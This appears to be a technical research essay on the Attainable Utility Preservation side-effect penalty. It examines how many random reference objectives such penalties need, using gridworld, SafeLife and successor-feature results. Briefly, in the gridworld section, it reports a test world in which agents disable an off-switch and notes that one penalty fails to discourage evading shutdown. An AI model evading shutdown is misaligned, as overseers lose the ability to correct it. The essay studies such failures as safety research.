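*Conservative Agency* asks whether optimal values for different objectives are generally correlated. Everyday experience suggests they are, since an hour spent on one activity is lost to all the others. Turner and colleagues argued that their experiments also supported this, because five random objectives were enough. If optimal values were mostly uncorrelated, they reasoned, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". When a single objective worked in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues suspected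 that optimal values are "heavily correlated across reward functions".

The vase example shows how such a correlation can arise even between unrelated objectives. If two objectives have independent random weights, their values under a fixed policy of leaving the vases alone have an average correlation of 0 over all combinations of intact and broken vases. Their optimal values have a correlation of about 0.5, because an intact vase can help but never hurt an agent that acts optimally.

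But needing only a few objectives is weak evidence that objectives are correlated. In the vase building, objectives respond to a given breakage independently of one another, yet five of them all miss it only 3% of the time. If objectives always responded to the same changes, one would work as well as five. The result in *Conservative Agency* does suggest that the side effect in that gridworld changed the optimal values of a sizeable share of random objectives.

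Turner and colleagues also thought that correlation might explain the success of an earlier method. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single system to estimate optimal values for many goals. They put the values in a table with one row per state and one column per goal, and approximated each entry by the product of a short vector for the state and a short vector for the goal. The length of these vectors sets the rank of the approximation. They then trained neural networks to produce the vectors, so the system could estimate values for goals it had not trained on.

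In a gridworld with four rooms, three numbers per state reproduced the broad shape of the optimal values. One of the three seemed to separate the corners from the interior, while the other two together identified the room. Schaul and colleagues also measured policy quality on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for optimal behaviour, and a rank of 7 gave about 0.9. Policy quality levelled off at a low rank, while the error in the values kept falling as the rank increased.

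This gap matters for AUP because the remaining errors in the values could distort the penalty, which depends on the size of the difference between acting and doing nothing. A coarse approximation may still be enough for choosing a good action, since the agent only has to rank the actions correctly.

The goals were also similar, since each was to reach a particular place. Even so, after training on goals in three of the four rooms, the system's policy quality on goals in the fourth was only 24%.

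Later work has mostly used low rank as a tool for learning. Rozada, Paternain and colleagues (2025) imposed low rank on the combined Q-values of several tasks in *A Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Value Functions in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, reasoning that closely related tasks often call for similar actions. They tested the method on a collection of pendulums and on wireless devices. *Accelerating Multi-Task Temporal Difference Learning under Low-Rank Representation* (2025) repeatedly reduces the values of tasks with the same dynamics to their leading directions during training. When such methods work, they show that the chosen tasks had something in common, which may not be true of arbitrary reward functions.

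*Bi-linear Value Networks for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes the assumption made by Schaul and colleagues. It still multiplies two vectors, but the goal vector also depends on the current state. The table of values for actions and goals then has low rank in any one state, but the full table for states and goals doesn't have to.

In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the values of up to 100 random auxiliary objectives under a random policy, then tested the learned features on five Atari games. A network twice the standard width did best with 10 objectives, and one eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100. The games were the same, so the best number of objectives depended partly on the network's capacity and can't be taken as the effective dimension of the games.

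The optimal values for a few objectives can be enough to work out those for another, even when the new values are not a weighted sum of the old ones. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. They extracted a model of how the arm moves from the agent's Q-values, and planning in that model gave nearly optimal results for a goal that required a certain velocity. The optimal Q-values for that goal were not a weighted sum of those for the four positions. Working them out took a planning step, which the AUP penalty does not have.

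### Correlated levels and uncorrelated changes

Even a strong correlation between optimal values would not show that one objective can replace another in an impact measure. The correlation describes how values vary over all states, whereas the penalty compares two outcomes of a single decision. A factor that affects every objective can therefore produce most of the correlation but cancel out of the penalty.

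Suppose a robot's battery charge varies uniformly from 0 to 10, and each unit of charge adds 10 to the optimal value of every objective. The optimal value of one objective is 5 higher while a blue vase is intact, and that of another is 5 higher while a red vase is intact. If each vase is broken in half of the states, independently of the other, the correlation between the two optimal values is 0.99. Breaking the blue vase leaves the charge practically the same as doing nothing would, but it lowers the first objective's optimal value by 5 without changing the second's.

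The building with many vases has the same property without a battery. Optimal values for two random objectives have a correlation of about 0.5 over all states. But the changes in these values caused by each of the 1,000 possible breakages have a correlation of about 0. Knowing whether a breakage lowers the optimal value for one objective doesn't help us predict whether it lowers the value for the other.

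The result also depends on which states are sampled. Suppose ordinary activity makes an objective's optimal value vary with a standard deviation of 5, and a broken machine lowers it by 50. If the machine is broken in one sampled state out of 100,000, the breakage accounts for about 0.1% of the variance, so a summary that keeps 99% of the variance could omit the breakage.

The conjecture supports using few objectives only if changes in the objectives' optimal values are correlated. A designer could test this by recording, for many decisions, how much each action changes every objective's optimal value compared with the no-op. The decisions would have to include actions that cause irreversible damage, which may be very rare in ordinary behaviour.

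## Experiments that varied the number of objectives

Turner and colleagues varied the number of reference objectives in two sets of experiments, one in small gridworlds (first posted in 2019) and one in SafeLife (2020). About five random objectives were enough in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, which has far more states, a single objective worked and sets of four or eight did worse. The extra objectives in SafeLife were probably copies of the first, so the experiment may not show how adding different objectives would affect the results.

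### Five gridworlds

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used five worlds with dozens of states each. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. In four of the worlds it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earns 1 for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Episodes last at most 20 steps. Each world has one side effect, and if the agent causes it, the researchers subtract 2 from its score. The agent never observes this deduction.

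For each trial, the researchers drew a new set of reference objectives, 30 by default, each giving every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned the optimal values from 4,000 episodes of random movement, then 2,000 in which it mostly followed its current policy under the penalty. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. The total change in value was divided by the total value of doing nothing. The reported learning curves are averages over 50 trials.

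Turner and colleagues reduced the number of objectives and found that "merely *five* sufficed", which they took as support for the conjecture that optimal values are correlated. Options, where the agent must not push a crate into a corner, was the world that needed five. It had more states than the other worlds, and its results worsened most when there were few objectives.

The figure of five is approximate. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that Options required about five objectives for good performance. In a list of open questions from December 2020, Turner and colleagues wrote that it took more than five to avoid the side effect consistently. Both statements can be true if five objectives prevent most accidents and a larger set prevents nearly all of them. Fifty trials also can't establish near-perfect reliability, because even 50 successes in a row would be compatible,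 at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of almost 6%.

### Why so few could work in Options

An agent in Options gives up very little by being careful. Suppose the safe route takes two extra steps. With γ = 0.996, the delay reduces the discounted reward for reaching the goal by 1 − 0.996², or 0.8%. At λ = 0.67, the push into the corner becomes the worse choice once it changes the total value of the reference objectives by about 1.2%. (This ignores the small penalties for ordinary moves.)

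A rough model shows how the number of objectives might matter. Suppose the agent could settle in any of 60 states and the push rules out half of them. The highest available random reward then falls on average from 60/61 to 30/31, a drop of 1.6%. Half of the objectives lose nothing, and the other half lose about 3.2% on average. If each of these lost exactly 3.2%, the penalty would be large enough to protect the crate in 50% of draws with one objective, 81% with five and 90% with 30.

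In this model, five objectives are usually enough because the average loss is slightly more than it takes to change the agent's route. That margin depends on the size of the world. With 1,024 states instead of 60, losing half of them lowers the highest reward by only 0.1%, so adding objectives would not make the agent take the longer route at this λ. The designer would have to raise λ or draw the rewards differently.

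Performance in Options also depended on γ and was best at about 0.996. With lower values of γ, each optimal value depends mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the penalty discourages ordinary movement. Under the bound for reversible changes, a change that takes 5 steps to undo can shift an optimal value by at most 2% of its range at γ = 0.996, but by as much as 41% at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, performance falls again because the agent needs more experience to learn the values.

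When Turner and colleagues made λ small, the agent began to push the crate into the corner. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal in worlds where doing so ends the episode. Once the episode ends, the agent can't collect reward for any reference objective, so the penalty equals λ and the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

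### One objective per state did not do better

The gridworld experiments also included relative reachability, which has a reference objective for every state. The table shows whether each agent achieved the best outcome in each world. One version of AUP looks a single step ahead, as in the standard penalty, and the other uses a perfect model of the world to compare outcomes up to nine steps ahead.

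| World | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, one step | AUP, nine steps | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | No | No | Yes | No |
| Offset | Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

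Relative reachability failed in two worlds where the nine-step version of AUP succeeded with 30 random objectives. Turner and colleagues attribute this to two design choices unrelated to the number of objectives. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it does not discourage the agent from evading shutdown. It also compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so after rescuing the vase and collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

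They tested both choices by changing AUP in the same ways. AUP with a penalty on losses alone failed Correction, and AUP with the never-acted comparison failed Offset. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices. (The one-step version of AUP fails Correction because the effect of disabling the switch is delayed.)

### SafeLife with a single objective

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Depending on the task, it earns rewards for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which have no effect on the reward but are easy to destroy.

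The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. The agent does not observe this score either.

Turner and colleagues could not reuse the objectives from the gridworlds. An agent would need an enormous amount of experience to learn optimal values for a separate random reward in each of billions of states. They used a neural network to produce a simpler objective, in three steps:

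1. The agent takes 100,000 random steps. The researchers use the resulting screens to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each screen and a decoder tries to reconstruct it. The encoder's output is a single number, and that number is the reward for the reference objective.
2. The agent spends one million steps learning the Q-values for this objective.
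3. A new agent trains on the actual task for 3.9 million steps, with the Q-values fixed and λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody designed this objective to protect green cells, but it isn't random in the way that a reward drawn independently for each state is. The encoder is trained to output one number that helps to reconstruct the screen, so that number probably reflects some large-scale feature of the level.

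The comparison used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the penalty. Each task had 18 runs, spread over four randomly generated sets of eight levels, and the researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. A variant replaced the encoder with a random projection, which shrinks the screen to a lower resolution and gives each remaining value a random weight between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted sum of those values.

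| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | 27.8% | Higher | Lower reward than AUP; lacklustre on side effects |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Same as PPO on both |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Reward like AUP's; 52% of PPO's side effects |

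One learned objective therefore reduced side effects on all four tasks, but the reduction was 61% on the task with random yellow cells and only a quarter on the removal task, which Turner and colleagues had thought was easier. They listed this among the results they could not explain.

Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its initial state. This agent caused fewer side effects than AUP on the removal task and the task with more green cells. That is unsurprising, because nothing in those levels changes on its own, so the penalty closely tracks the side-effect score. But the agent earned less reward than AUP on every task, and it usually earned none where yellow cells appear at random.

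An agent could learn to cause damage that its one fixed objective does not measure, and longer training would give it more opportunity to do so. Turner and colleagues tested this by extending three runs from 5 million to 15 million steps. The side-effect score fell by 24%, 53% and 12% on the three tasks without yellow cells and rose by 17% on the task with them. Three runs are too few to show whether the increase was real, but the agents did not generally learn to evade the penalty.

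The weak results for random projections could be partly due to a penalty that was too weak. In the published settings, λ was 0.001 for the projection, but rose to 0.1 for the encoder. The two kinds of reward have different scales, so the projection's penalty was not necessarily a hundred times weaker, but the researchers did not report tuning λ separately for each kind of objective.

### Were the extra objectives different?

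Turner and colleagues then tried sets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 objectives on the easy building task. In the gridworlds, larger sets had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. But in SafeLife, sets of 4 and 8 performed poorly. This surprised them, and they asked why more than two objectives should do worse than one.

The sweep over the number of objectives kept every other setting at its default, including an encoder that outputs a single number. The published algorithm trains one encoder for the whole set of objectives. According to the main text, the reference reward in this case is the encoder's output, so all the objectives in a set of eight would be identical. According to the appendix, each objective multiplies that output by its own random number between 0 and 1, so the eight objectives would differ only in scale and would still reward the same thing.

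Rescaling a reward by a positive number rescales its optimal values by the same number and leaves the best policy unchanged. With exact optimal values, the penalty from eight rescaled copies is therefore the penalty from the unscaled reward multiplied by the average of the eight random numbers. For example, using two copies with multipliers of 0.3 and 0.7 is the same as using the encoder's output with λ cut in half. Using several identical objectives is the same as using one of them with the same λ.

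If the paper describes the procedure correctly, no SafeLife run used two different reference objectives at once, so the sweep does not show that eight different objectives are worse than one.

The copies could still differ in practice, because the researchers trained a separate network for each and the networks would make different errors. Suppose each network's estimate of a change in value has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute estimate is then about 0.80σ for an action that changes nothing and about 2.02σ for an action that changes the value by 2σ. Averaging the absolute estimates over eight networks makes the penalty more consistent among actions with the same true effect, but an action that changes nothing still receives an unwarranted penalty of about 0.80σ on average.

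Averaging the eight copies' estimates before taking the absolute value would let positive and negative errors partly cancel, reducing the penalty on the harmless action to 0.80σ/√8, or 0.28σ. But even with AUP's formula, nothing in this model would make eight copies do worse than one.

Chance is one possible explanation. In this sweep, the default setting had just over half of PPO's side effects and 98% of its reward. In the main experiment on the same task, it had 27.8% of PPO's side effects. The sweep averaged the last 100 episodes of five runs on each of three sets of levels, and Turner and colleagues found that results varied a lot between sets. They used the same levels for every number of objectives, so the comparison within the sweep was fair, but three sets is a small sample to generalise from.

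The random multipliers could also have affected the results. They average one half, so if the researchers applied them only to the larger sets, the penalty for those sets would have been about half as strong. Nothing in the paper suggests that they did this, but the two descriptions of the procedure leave it unclear.

### Wider encoders

A separate sweep set the encoder's width, the number of values it outputs, to 1, 4, 16 and 64. At widths above 1, the reference reward is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, with random weights between 0 and 1. All these runs used one objective, so the sweep changed what the objective rewards, not the number of objectives.

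Wider encoders mostly led to more side effects. Turner and colleagues attributed this to the agent's slower progress in learning the reference objectives that came from wider encoders. The slower learning still puzzled them, because one might expect a richer description of the screen to make the objective easier to learn.

An exception occurred when every episode took place in a new level. AUP with a 16-output encoder could then reduce side effects substantially without reducing the reward. With a single output, the agent earned less as the number of training levels grew. Turner and colleagues suspected that one number could not properly describe so many levels, which would make the reference reward noisy and hard to learn. In every condition they tested, from 8 levels to an unlimited supply, AUP had fewer side effects than PPO even with the worst number of outputs.

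With an encoder of width Z, a designer can also draw at most Z linearly independent objectives, because every reward is a weighted sum of the same Z numbers. Testing eight independent objectives would therefore need a width of at least eight. The published sweeps varied the width and the number of objectives separately, so no run combined a wide encoder with several objectives.

Even with a wide encoder, weights between 0 and 1 would make the objectives resemble one another. If the encoder's outputs are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, the correlation between two random rewards is about the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight, which is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. The positive average matters here because the weights apply to features of the screen, so it does not cancel as it would if each state had its own random reward. Drawing the weights between −1 and 1 would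 reduce the expected correlation to 0.

### Why one objective worked

Turner and colleagues suggested several explanations for the SafeLife results, and these make different predictions.

If poorly learned values explain why larger sets did worse, separately trained networks should disagree about the same change. The objectives in each set were identical or proportional, so their exact optimal values should be too, and any departure from that is learning error. Comparing the eight networks' estimates on the same screens would measure this error without any new training, but the published results do not include that comparison. Slow learning with wide encoders makes the explanation plausible for the width sweep, but in the sweep over the number of objectives, each network had the same kind of reward and the same million steps, whether it was one of two or one of eight.

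Accidental reward shaping may explain the high task rewards. Shaping means adding rewards that help an agent learn faster, and designers usually need to know the task to do it well. On the easy building task, PPO took 2 million steps to level off. AUP started training on the task at step 1.1 million and matched PPO by step 2.5 million, after about 1.4 million steps of task training. It overtook PPO by step 2.8 million.

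Faster learning alone would not explain why the agent spared the green cells. Turner and colleagues also tried using the task reward as the reference objective. The resulting agent was similar to PPO in both reward and side effects, which they explained by saying that changes in the optimal value for the task did not correspond to side effects. So adding a penalty of this form is not enough, because the content of the reference objective also matters.

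When Turner and colleagues announced the paper, a reader asked whether they had tested a discount factor of 0 for the reference objectives, to learn how much of the benefit came from the encoder or the projection. Turner replied that the penalty would be zero. The reward depends only on the current state, so every action has the same Q-value when future rewards are ignored. A more informative control would take the penalty from an untrained network and scale it to the same average size. If side effects fell just as much, the learned values could not be responsible.

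The remaining explanation is that the objectives are correlated. Turner and colleagues supposed that destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value for many objectives at once, so almost any one of them would reflect the damage. The agent that used the task reward as its reference is a counterexample to the strongest version of this idea. The difference between the encoder and the random projection is also evidence against it, but only weak evidence, because the two objectives also differed in how well the agent learned them and in the value of λ.

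A fairer test of the correlation would train agents with many different single objectives on the same levels, after checking that each agent had learned its reference values well. If the side-effect scores were similar, any one of the objectives would be enough in that environment. If they varied widely, the result from a single encoder would be partly due to luck. The sweep over larger sets cannot answer this question, because copies of one objective are always perfectly correlated.

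### Counts from representation learning

Researchers who use extra objectives to train an agent's features have also found that small sets can work best. In Atari experiments by Farebrother and colleagues, each objective gave a reward of 1 on a random set of screens. The smallest networks learned their best features with 10 or fewer objectives, and the largest networks learned theirs with 50 to 100.

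Farebrother and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, where Lyle and colleagues got the best performance on a few Atari games with a single extra objective and a standard-sized network. Farebrother and colleagues suggested that one objective may produce much richer features than researchers had expected, but said that the effect of any particular objective on a network of fixed size is still poorly understood.

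The resemblance to SafeLife is superficial. In these experiments all the objectives shared one network, so adding objectives could displace useful features, and larger networks could use more objectives. In SafeLife each objective had its own network, so adding a second could not reduce the capacity available for the first.

An agent that plays Atari also learns how to weight its features for the game at hand and can ignore those that don't help, whereas the AUP penalty gives each objective equal weight and uses only the size of each change. A set of features can support a high game score without representing a rare irreversible event, but an impact measure that misses such an event could fail at its purpose. The values in these experiments came from a fixed random policy, so they did not involve the maximum over policies that lets an optimal value stay the same when the agent loses an option.

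These counts are evidence of how many prediction tasks a network can learn from, but they do not support choosing any particular number of reference objectives for a penalty.

### Experiments since 2020

Later experiments have mostly changed other parts of the method. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* again tested agents in two of the small gridworlds, Options and Damage, with 20 random objectives. This time a planning algorithm computed the optimal values for the reference objectives, so errors in those values could not explain the results.

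In Options, the AUP agent beat the unpenalised agent by an average of 15.59 points on the 1,000 random objectives used for scoring, with a median of 10.27. In Damage, the median difference was −0.03, so the penalty made almost no difference for a typical random objective. The researchers did not know why the results differed between the two worlds. They did not vary the number of reference objectives, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether 20 was more than necessary in Options or too few in Damage.

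They also scored each agent on the intended objective with all its signs reversed. The AUP agent did worse than the unpenalised agent on this reversed objective by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage, whereas it did better on the intended one by 472 and 495. It lost a few points while waiting to learn the objective, because it had not caused the side effect that the reversed objective rewards. It could still cause the side effect later, whereas the unpenalised agent could not undo it.

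*Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a GitHub repository by udeepam, adapts AUP to the Procgen Benchmark, OpenAI's collection of randomly generated video games. The program takes a folder of learned Q-functions as input, which suggests that a user could try several objectives, but the repository includes no results.

The 2026 experiments in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* varied the number of objectives from 1 to 10, and larger sets kept the rate of violations closer to its target. These objectives, however, were scores given by language models rather than optimal values.

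None of these experiments repeats the SafeLife sweep with objectives that differ from one another. A repeat would need an encoder with at least as many dimensions as there are objectives in the largest set, both positive and negative weights, and enough separate draws of each set size to distinguish the effect of the number of objectives from random variation between draws. It would also need λ tuned for each set size, so that a change in penalty strength was not mistaken for an effect of adding objectives.

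## Choosing or learning objectives instead of drawing them at random

Choosing the objectives can greatly reduce the number a designer needs. In the building with 1,000 vases, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, optimal values run from 0 to 100. Suppose the designer wants every breakage to change some optimal value by more than 4.9, the threshold that permits changes the agent can undo in 5 steps. An objective that divides its reward equally among 20 intact vases loses 5 when one of them breaks. Dividing the reward among more vases makes each loss too small to exceed the threshold. Fifty chosen objectives with 20 vases each therefore cover the building. If each objective instead uses 20 vases drawn at random, and is equally likely to reward each one for being intact or broken, it protects a given vase with probability 1%. A 99% chance of covering every vase then takes 1,146 objectives.

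But to choose the 50 objectives, the designer has to list the vases, and reference objectives were meant to make such lists unnecessary. Researchers have therefore looked for objectives they can derive from the world without knowing what the agent might damage.

### One objective per state

Relative reachability uses every state as a goal. Suppose a goal is *a* steps away from the agent's current state, and would have been *b* steps away if the agent had done nothing. The penalty for that goal is γ^b − γ^a, or 0 if this is negative, and the overall penalty is the average over all goals.

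Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*) derived a similar measure from the idea that the agent may later receive another task in the same world. They reward the agent for staying able to complete this future task, which is to reach a particular state, with all states equally likely to be chosen. On its own, this reward also encourages the agent to interfere with people's plans. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep future tasks involving the sushi possible. The researchers therefore capped the credit for each task at what the agent would have received by doing nothing. When outcomes are certain, this capped reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

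They estimated the average over future tasks from a sample of 10 goals. With exact values, the agent caused no side effects in any of the three worlds where they tested for them. But the algorithm draws new goals at every step and so needs values for every possible goal, which means the result doesn't show that 10 fixed reference objectives would be enough. The exact method ran out of memory in a larger world, where the agent has to collect three coins without getting any of three boxes permanently stuck.

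The learned goal-value method of Schaul and colleagues did run in that world, using five numbers to represent the state and five to represent the goal. With this method, the agent caused about 1.0 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. An agent rewarded only for staying able to return to its starting state also caused 3. It lost that ability as soon as it collected a coin, so it had no further reason to avoid side effects.

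Goals that specify a complete state also protect the vases unevenly. In the vase building, each goal fixes the condition of all 1,000 vases, so the first breakage makes half of the goals unreachable, the second another quarter, and the eleventh only about 0.05%. With 10 fixed goals, four breakages would more likely than not make all of them unreachable, and the agent could then break the remaining vases without penalty. The 50 chosen objectives protect every vase equally, because each vase is worth 5 regardless of the condition of the others.

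### Successor features

If many objectives are combinations of a few, the designer can compute values for those few and combine them. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, describe the standard way to do this. The designer picks d features, φ_1 to φ_d, each of which assigns a number to every pair of state and action. The successor feature ψ_i is the discounted total of φ_i that a fixed policy collects. If a reward function is the weighted sum

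r = w_1φ_1 + … + w_dφ_d,

then its value under that policy is w_1ψ_1 + … + w_dψ_d. The features act as d reference objectives, and their values determine the value of every reward function in their span.

In the crate world with γ = 0.9, let the features be indicators for the centre and the corner, and let the reward be 2 in the centre and 5 in the corner. If the policy pushes the crate to the side and leaves it there, the indicators have values of 1 and 0 starting from the centre, so the policy's value is 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2.

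Optimal values do not add up in this way, and the error can reverse the sign of a change. From the centre, the weighted sum of the indicators' optimal values is 65, while the true optimal value is 47. From the corner, both are 50. Wedging the crate in the corner therefore lowers the weighted sum by 15 but raises the true optimal value by 3.

An agent can partly make up for the fixed policy by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value under that policy. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues note that the resulting policy is at least as good as the fixed one but not always optimal. For example, suppose a mouse can reach a piece of cheese only through a narrow corridor between lava. Under the optimal policy, the mouse walks straight through. A mouse moving at random would probably fall into the lava, so the random policy's values are negative near the corridor. A mouse that uses those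 values to choose its actions stays away and never gets the cheese.

An impact measure that used the random walk's values would have a similar problem. If an agent sealed the corridor, the optimal value for the mouse would fall to 0, but the random walk's value would rise to 0, because the walker could no longer fall into the lava. AUP would still count this rise as a change because it takes the absolute value, but the size of the change would depend on the danger to a random walker instead of the loss of the cheese.

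Distance also matters much more under a random walk. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 30 steps away along a corridor is worth 0.74 to an agent that walks straight to it, but only 0.014 to a random walker if the corridor extends far in both directions. Losing that reward would look about 50 times less serious under the random walk.

### The best features for an unknown task

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, worked out which d features give the best average performance when the task is unknown. The answer covers three models of random tasks:

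- Every pair of state and action has an independent Gaussian reward.
- The agent must reach a single pair, chosen at random.
- A random number of pairs, scattered over the world, have rewards of random size and sign.

All three models depend on how often an exploration policy visits each pair. For example, the second is more likely to pick a goal that the policy visits often.

A penalty with weight T for deviating from the exploration policy keeps the agent close to it. For each new task, the agent approximates the reward by a weighted sum of the features, estimates the exploration policy's Q-values for that sum, and makes the actions with higher Q-values somewhat more likely. Ollivier's results hold for large T, with an error on the order of 1/T².

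An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the exploration policy might take in the same state. In this setting, the loss from using imperfect features is proportional to the average squared error in the advantages. The best features are therefore the reward functions that have the largest advantages for their size.

These features turn out to be the same for all three models. When outcomes are certain, they are the leading eigenfunctions of

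S + S* − (1 − γ²)S*S,

where S = (I − γP)^-1 is the exploration policy's successor representation for pairs of state and action, and S* is the corresponding table for the same process run backwards in time. An eigenfunction is a pattern that the operator only rescales, and the leading ones have the largest scale factors. As γ approaches 1, the formula reduces to S + S*, and the best features are patterns that vary slowly across the world. When γ is close to 0, the best features are sharp local differences, because the agent only needs to compare immediate rewards.

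Ollivier also proved that the Bellman error, a common measure of learning error, doesn't help in choosing features under the first two task models. This error is the mismatch between an estimated Q-value and the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later. With n states and A actions, its expected total square is nA − d for any d linearly independent features, whether or not they are useful.

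AUP also compares actions taken from the same state, so advantages are closer to what it measures than values are. But describing them can take more features. Consider a random walk on a ring of 100 states with γ = 0.99, and suppose rewards depend only on the state. If the reward is a wave with j full cycles around the ring, the typical size of its advantages is

γ sin θ/(1 − γ cos θ)

times the size of the reward, where θ = 2πj/100. A constant reward has no advantages at all, and the factor is largest, at 7.0, for two cycles. The stable rank is 12.5, compared with 3.6 for the values. Accounting for 99% of the squared variation takes 60 directions for the advantages and 16 for the values.

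Ollivier's result has limited implications for side effects, partly because it assumes that the agent stays close to the exploration policy. AUP instead uses optimal values, which may require very different behaviour. Ollivier notes that it is unclear how far the approximation extends in practice.

The other assumption is that the exploration policy keeps returning to every state, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run. A random explorer in the vase building would eventually break every vase and never see an intact one again. Intact vases would have no weight, so the best features would contain no information about them. Restarting the explorer with all the vases intact would give intact vases some weight, but only from the time before the explorer breaks them.

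### Learned bases

Forward-backward representations aim to predict optimal values rather than the values of a fixed policy. A backward network maps each state-action pair to d numbers. Multiplying these by the pair's reward and averaging over pairs gives z, a code of d numbers for the whole reward function. A forward network takes a state, an action and z, and outputs another d numbers. Their dot product with z is the predicted optimal Q-value. Because the forward network's output depends on z, the slope of the prediction with respect to the reward can change where the best policy changes, as it does for optimal values.

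Zheng and colleagues, who proved that a short code cannot be exact for every reward, also found the method hard to train because the forward network determines the policy, which in turn determines what the network should predict. In a world with three states and three actions, the network had not converged to the right answer after 100,000 training steps. The researchers then tried a simpler version that learns values only for a fixed policy. Its errors fell to 10^-7 or less within 40,000 steps, and it performed 24% better on average across ten standard benchmark domains. This advantage came from easier training, because the simpler version makes only one step of improvement on the fixed policy and may not find the optimal one.

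*Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi et al., 2024) builds a basis for behaviour instead of rewards. Under any policy, the discounted visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted arrivals. These equations are linear and the same for every policy, so every policy's visit vector is a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors. Only the weights depend on the policy. For a new reward, the agent looks for the weights that give the highest total reward without making any visit count negative. The best weights need not be a linear function of the reward, so this method avoids the error in the crate example.

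However, an exact basis is large. In a world with n states and A actions, a given starting point has nA visit counts and n equations, which leaves n(A − 1) free directions, or 300 for 100 states and four actions. Agarwal and colleagues used representations with 128 numbers in tests on simulated robots and other continuous control tasks. They said that the right size remains unclear, and that a small representation can miss details when the world does not change smoothly. A vase breaking is an example of such an abrupt change.

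### How many spectral features are enough

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a limited number of features leaves out. It splits the advantage into an immediate part and a delayed part. The immediate part is the difference in reward between the available actions, which the designer can calculate without any features. For the delayed part, it tabulates how each action changes later visits, compared with the average action in the same state. The singular value decomposition of this table gives features in order of strength.

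With n states, at most n − 1 of these features are needed to reproduce the delayed part exactly for every reward, regardless of the number of actions, A. If only k features are used, the k strongest minimise both the average error over random rewards and the largest error for rewards of a fixed size. Compressing both parts together, as Ollivier's features do, leaves some unavoidable worst-case error until there are n(A − 1) features.

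The table shows the error in the delayed part with eight features, where 0 is perfect and 1 means the features capture nothing.

| World | Features for an exact result | Delayed part only | Both parts together | Forward-backward with a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid World | 49 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Four rooms | 103 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Taxi | 399 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The best eight features account for only 34% of the squared strength of the delayed part in Grid World, 18% in the four rooms and 4% in Taxi.

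The result can be much worse for a particular reward. In Taxi, the agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off at their destination. Only 4 of the 2,400 state-action pairs earn the delivery reward, and the exploration policy rarely reaches them. The 64 strongest features contain 0.88% of the delayed signal for this reward, so a designer who had values for those features could predict almost nothing about how an action affects deliveries. The features after the 256th contain 66% of the signal. When the agent chose its actions using exact features, it made almost no progress with 280 of them and became optimal only with all 399.

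The number of features needed fell sharply when the researchers used their knowledge of the delivery reward. They took the part of the reward that the strongest features miss, calculated its value function under the exploration policy, and used this function to adjust the agent's rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The agent then became optimal with four exact features, so one function made for this task replaced the other 395. With learned features, the same adjustment gave 47% of the possible improvement, compared with about zero without it.

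Simpler tasks need a smaller share of the features. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested an agent in a maze with 84 cells and four actions, or 336 state-action pairs. Using the 128 eigenvectors of the random walk that vary most slowly, the agent maintained nearly the maximum return as the goal moved between two places. The agent does not need to learn a separate value function for each feature, because if φ is an eigenvector of the policy's transition matrix with eigenvalue λ, its successor feature is φ/(1 − γλ).

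### What each choice would miss

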